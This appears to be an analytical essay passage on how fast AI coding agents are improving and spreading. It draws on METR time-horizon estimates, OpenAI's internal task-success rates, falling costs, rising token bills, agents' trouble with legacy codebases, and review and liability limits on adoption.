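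METR (2026) estimated that models' time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, roughly tripling each year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. The best public models reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

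Forecasters have struggled to keep up with this measure too. In April and May 2026, the same expert panel expected the longest horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that Anthropic's Mythos had reached a horizon of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The median expert expected eight hours by 2030. Even at the old doubling time of seven months, the horizon would grow from three hours to eight in less than a year.

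Developers who can trust an agent with a day's work have much less reason to write code themselves, but a rising time horizon is better evidence of which tasks they could hand over than of which ones they will. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures something closer to actual use. It estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, so these are probably easier for agents than the ones staff keep. But an agent that needs help may still write every line, so the AI-written share of the code could be far above 46%.

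AI may also be speeding up its own improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it going further. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

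Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress has accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, which allows developers to train models on huge numbers of them. Judgement has improved less. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Tests and compilers can check whether code works, but nothing comparable can check whether a feature was worth building. The share of code that AI writes could therefore keep rising quickly while people still make most of the decisions.

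Prices are falling too. In 2025 Amodei estimated that the cost of a given level of model ability was falling about fourfold a year. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year.

### What may hold it back

AI coding bills haven't fallen as models have become cheaper. Gartner (2026) forecasts that AI coding will cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028, because developers use more and more tokens, the units of text that models process and vendors charge for. If the price of a task falls to a quarter and a developer gives AI ten times as many tasks, she spends two and a half times as much. OpenAI's median researcher already used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $528,000 over 220 working days, several times what most developers earn. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but a customer with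 the same usage would. ITPro reported that 89% of enterprises have scaled back AI deployments over token costs.

High agent bills will not necessarily send developers back to writing code by hand. Say a developer costs $80 an hour and a fix takes her 15 minutes by hand, or $20. With an agent, she spends five minutes describing and checking the fix, which costs about $7, so the agent is cheaper unless its session costs more than $13. Firms will sooner cut optional work. Suppose people write 20 lines, and agents write 80 that people would once have written and another 100 for optional extras. AI's share is 90%. If the firm cancels the extras, the share falls to 80%, even though people still write the same 20 lines.

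Old systems are a harder obstacle. DesignVerse, a company in Bucharest, tested two widely used agents on 15 private codebases in banking, aviation, defence and other industries. Each was 15 to 20 years old and had over a million lines, mostly in Ada, C++ or COBOL. *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents used the organisation's own components only 55–59% of the time and otherwise invented components or brought in public ones. Given the same task again, they gave the same answer 61–69% of the time. DesignVerse's own product scored 92% and 97% on these two measures.

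DesignVerse sells a product meant to fix these failures and compared it with agents that had no custom instructions, so the gap probably overstates the improvement a careful customer would see. It also ran the product on its own model, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from better information about the company. Still, Google's researchers likewise found that AI-written code neglected shared libraries. The failures would slow the growth of AI's share mainly where they make an agent's work more trouble than it saves, because code that uses the wrong component is still logged as AI-written.

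Internal procedures also slow adoption at large companies. Amodei told Patel that big enterprises were adopting Claude Code many months later than start-ups because they had to consult lawyers, arrange access for everyone and change security permissions. This only postpones the rise in AI's share, and DX's figures suggest that much of the delay was over by mid-2026.

As in the bottleneck model, review and liability limit how many changes a team can merge, but AI could still have written all of them. Sean Tibor, who directs cloud engineering at the food company Mondelēz, told CIO Dive that staff "still have to be heavily accountable" for the code they generate. A bank or an aircraft maker could accept that and still let models write every line, provided that someone qualified checks and signs for the result, but it could not easily stop checking. ITPro reports that Anthropic has been testing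 a service called Claude Ship, in which agents approve code changes automatically, and that the company warns it may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. Given that warning, a firm that switches the service on will have to answer for the problems it misses.
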